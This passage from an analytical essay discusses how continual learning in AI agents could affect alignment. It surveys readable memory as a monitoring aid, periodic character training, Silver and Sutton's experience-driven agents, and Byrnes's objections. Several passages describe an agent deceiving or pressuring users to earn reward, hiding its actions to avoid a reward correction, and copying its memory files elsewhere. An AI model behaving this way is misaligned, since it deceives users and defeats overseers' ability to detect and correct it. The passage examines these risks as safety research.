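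The essay considers continual learning much less dangerous if developers limit how far a model may change and store what it learns in a form people can read. Developers could then filter the memories, delete bad ones and return the model to its tested state. A monitor could also read the memories for signs of a changing goal, and one commenter on the essay suggests that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal more about its values than its replies do. But the effects of a readable memory may not be obvious. The programming strategies in *Your Agent May Misevolve* were ordinary text, and they still cut refusals by 45 points. Text files are also easier for an agent to copy elsewhere than model weights are.

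Human oversight can continue as well. The essay suggests adding a small amount of character training, which teaches a model the personality and values its developer wants, before each new version goes out. It compares this to Cursor's cycle but describes a daily version. Jackson and colleagues' post shows that a company can retrain and test a model several times a day, but it doesn't mention character training, so it provides no evidence that regular character training would keep a model's values stable.

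In an experiment in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers taught a model a trait and used ordinary examples to preserve its general abilities. The model kept the trait when they mixed in the ordinary examples from the start, but when they added the same examples afterwards, the trait weakened as the model's score on a science test recovered. The two results come from separate runs, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. For continual learning, this suggests mixing character training with new experience instead of doing the character training only at the beginning.

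Continual learning could also let developers correct mistakes faster, by retraining a model as soon as they see it behave badly in a new situation. But according to the essay, a method that teaches skills well may not teach values equally well.

According to the essay, companies will probably be wary of giving the public the most dangerous version, agents whose changes are both unlimited and unreadable. They could instead use such agents internally and periodically release tested copies. But if these agents turned out to be much more capable, competition from openly available ones could push companies to release them anyway.

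### Learners that depend mainly on experience

If much greater sample efficiency made each label and each episode in the dilution example count for ten times as much, the prior's weight would fall from 2.2% to 0.2%, while the labels would still have about 9%. A benign prior from human text would therefore offer less protection, and the learner's behaviour would depend mainly on the relative weight of its experience and any continuing oversight.

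The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton expect experience to become AI's main source of learning. Their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that human data is running out as a source of progress in areas such as mathematics, programming and science, and that imitation alone can't take AI far beyond what people know. Their example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

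Silver and Sutton imagine agents that learn over months or years from the effects of their actions. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. The user could state a goal, such as getting fitter, and a separate network could learn from the user's reactions how to combine the measurements into a reward. A little human feedback could then direct a lot of learning. Silver and Sutton accept that such agents would give people fewer chances to intervene, but they expect people to be able to correct a bad reward gradually as its effects become visible.

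Steven Byrnes, who found the optimists' case plausible for today's language models, makes a more pessimistic argument about learners that work like a human brain. A language model trained to predict human text can produce the same text, so imitation directly affects its behaviour. A person who watches a burglar learns how burglary works but doesn't automatically start burgling houses. On Byrnes's account, people imitate others when they find doing so rewarding, for instance because they admire the person they are imitating. A brain-like learner could therefore understand human values in detail without adopting them. Its goals would depend mainly on its reward function, the rule that determines what it finds rewarding.

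In a 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes argued that their proposal doesn't solve the problem of a bad reward. An agent whose reward depends on a user's apparent satisfaction could earn more of it by deceiving or pressuring the user. Correcting the reward gradually might also fail, because a capable agent that expected a correction to reduce its reward would have a reason to hide what it was doing. If Byrnes is right, even a perfect understanding of the training text would provide little protection against a bad reward.

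*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes Byrnes's definition of "open-ended continual learning", which means inventing new fields of knowledge, and then further fields based on those, without human input. Byrnes believes that language models can't do this and that, if they could, they would have to keep updating their weights. Solving hard problems within an existing field would not meet this definition, so it doesn't settle whether language models can learn in this way.

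These arguments are about future systems, and each depends on assumptions that may be wrong. Developers might build a highly sample-efficient learner from a pretrained language model, which would already have habits learned from human text before it began learning from experience. They could also include some character training in every update. Whether that was enough would depend on how the learner weighed a rater's correction against rewards from its work.

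People are also evidence that a reward-driven learner can turn out kind. Byrnes attributes human kindness largely to innate social drives, such as the pleasure of being liked by people we admire, and argues that researchers don't yet understand these drives well enough to build them into an AI. A critic could reply that upbringing and culture contribute more to kindness than these drives do, in which case good teaching might matter more than the exact reward function. We can't settle this by looking at people, because nearly everyone who receives a moral education also has the social drives.
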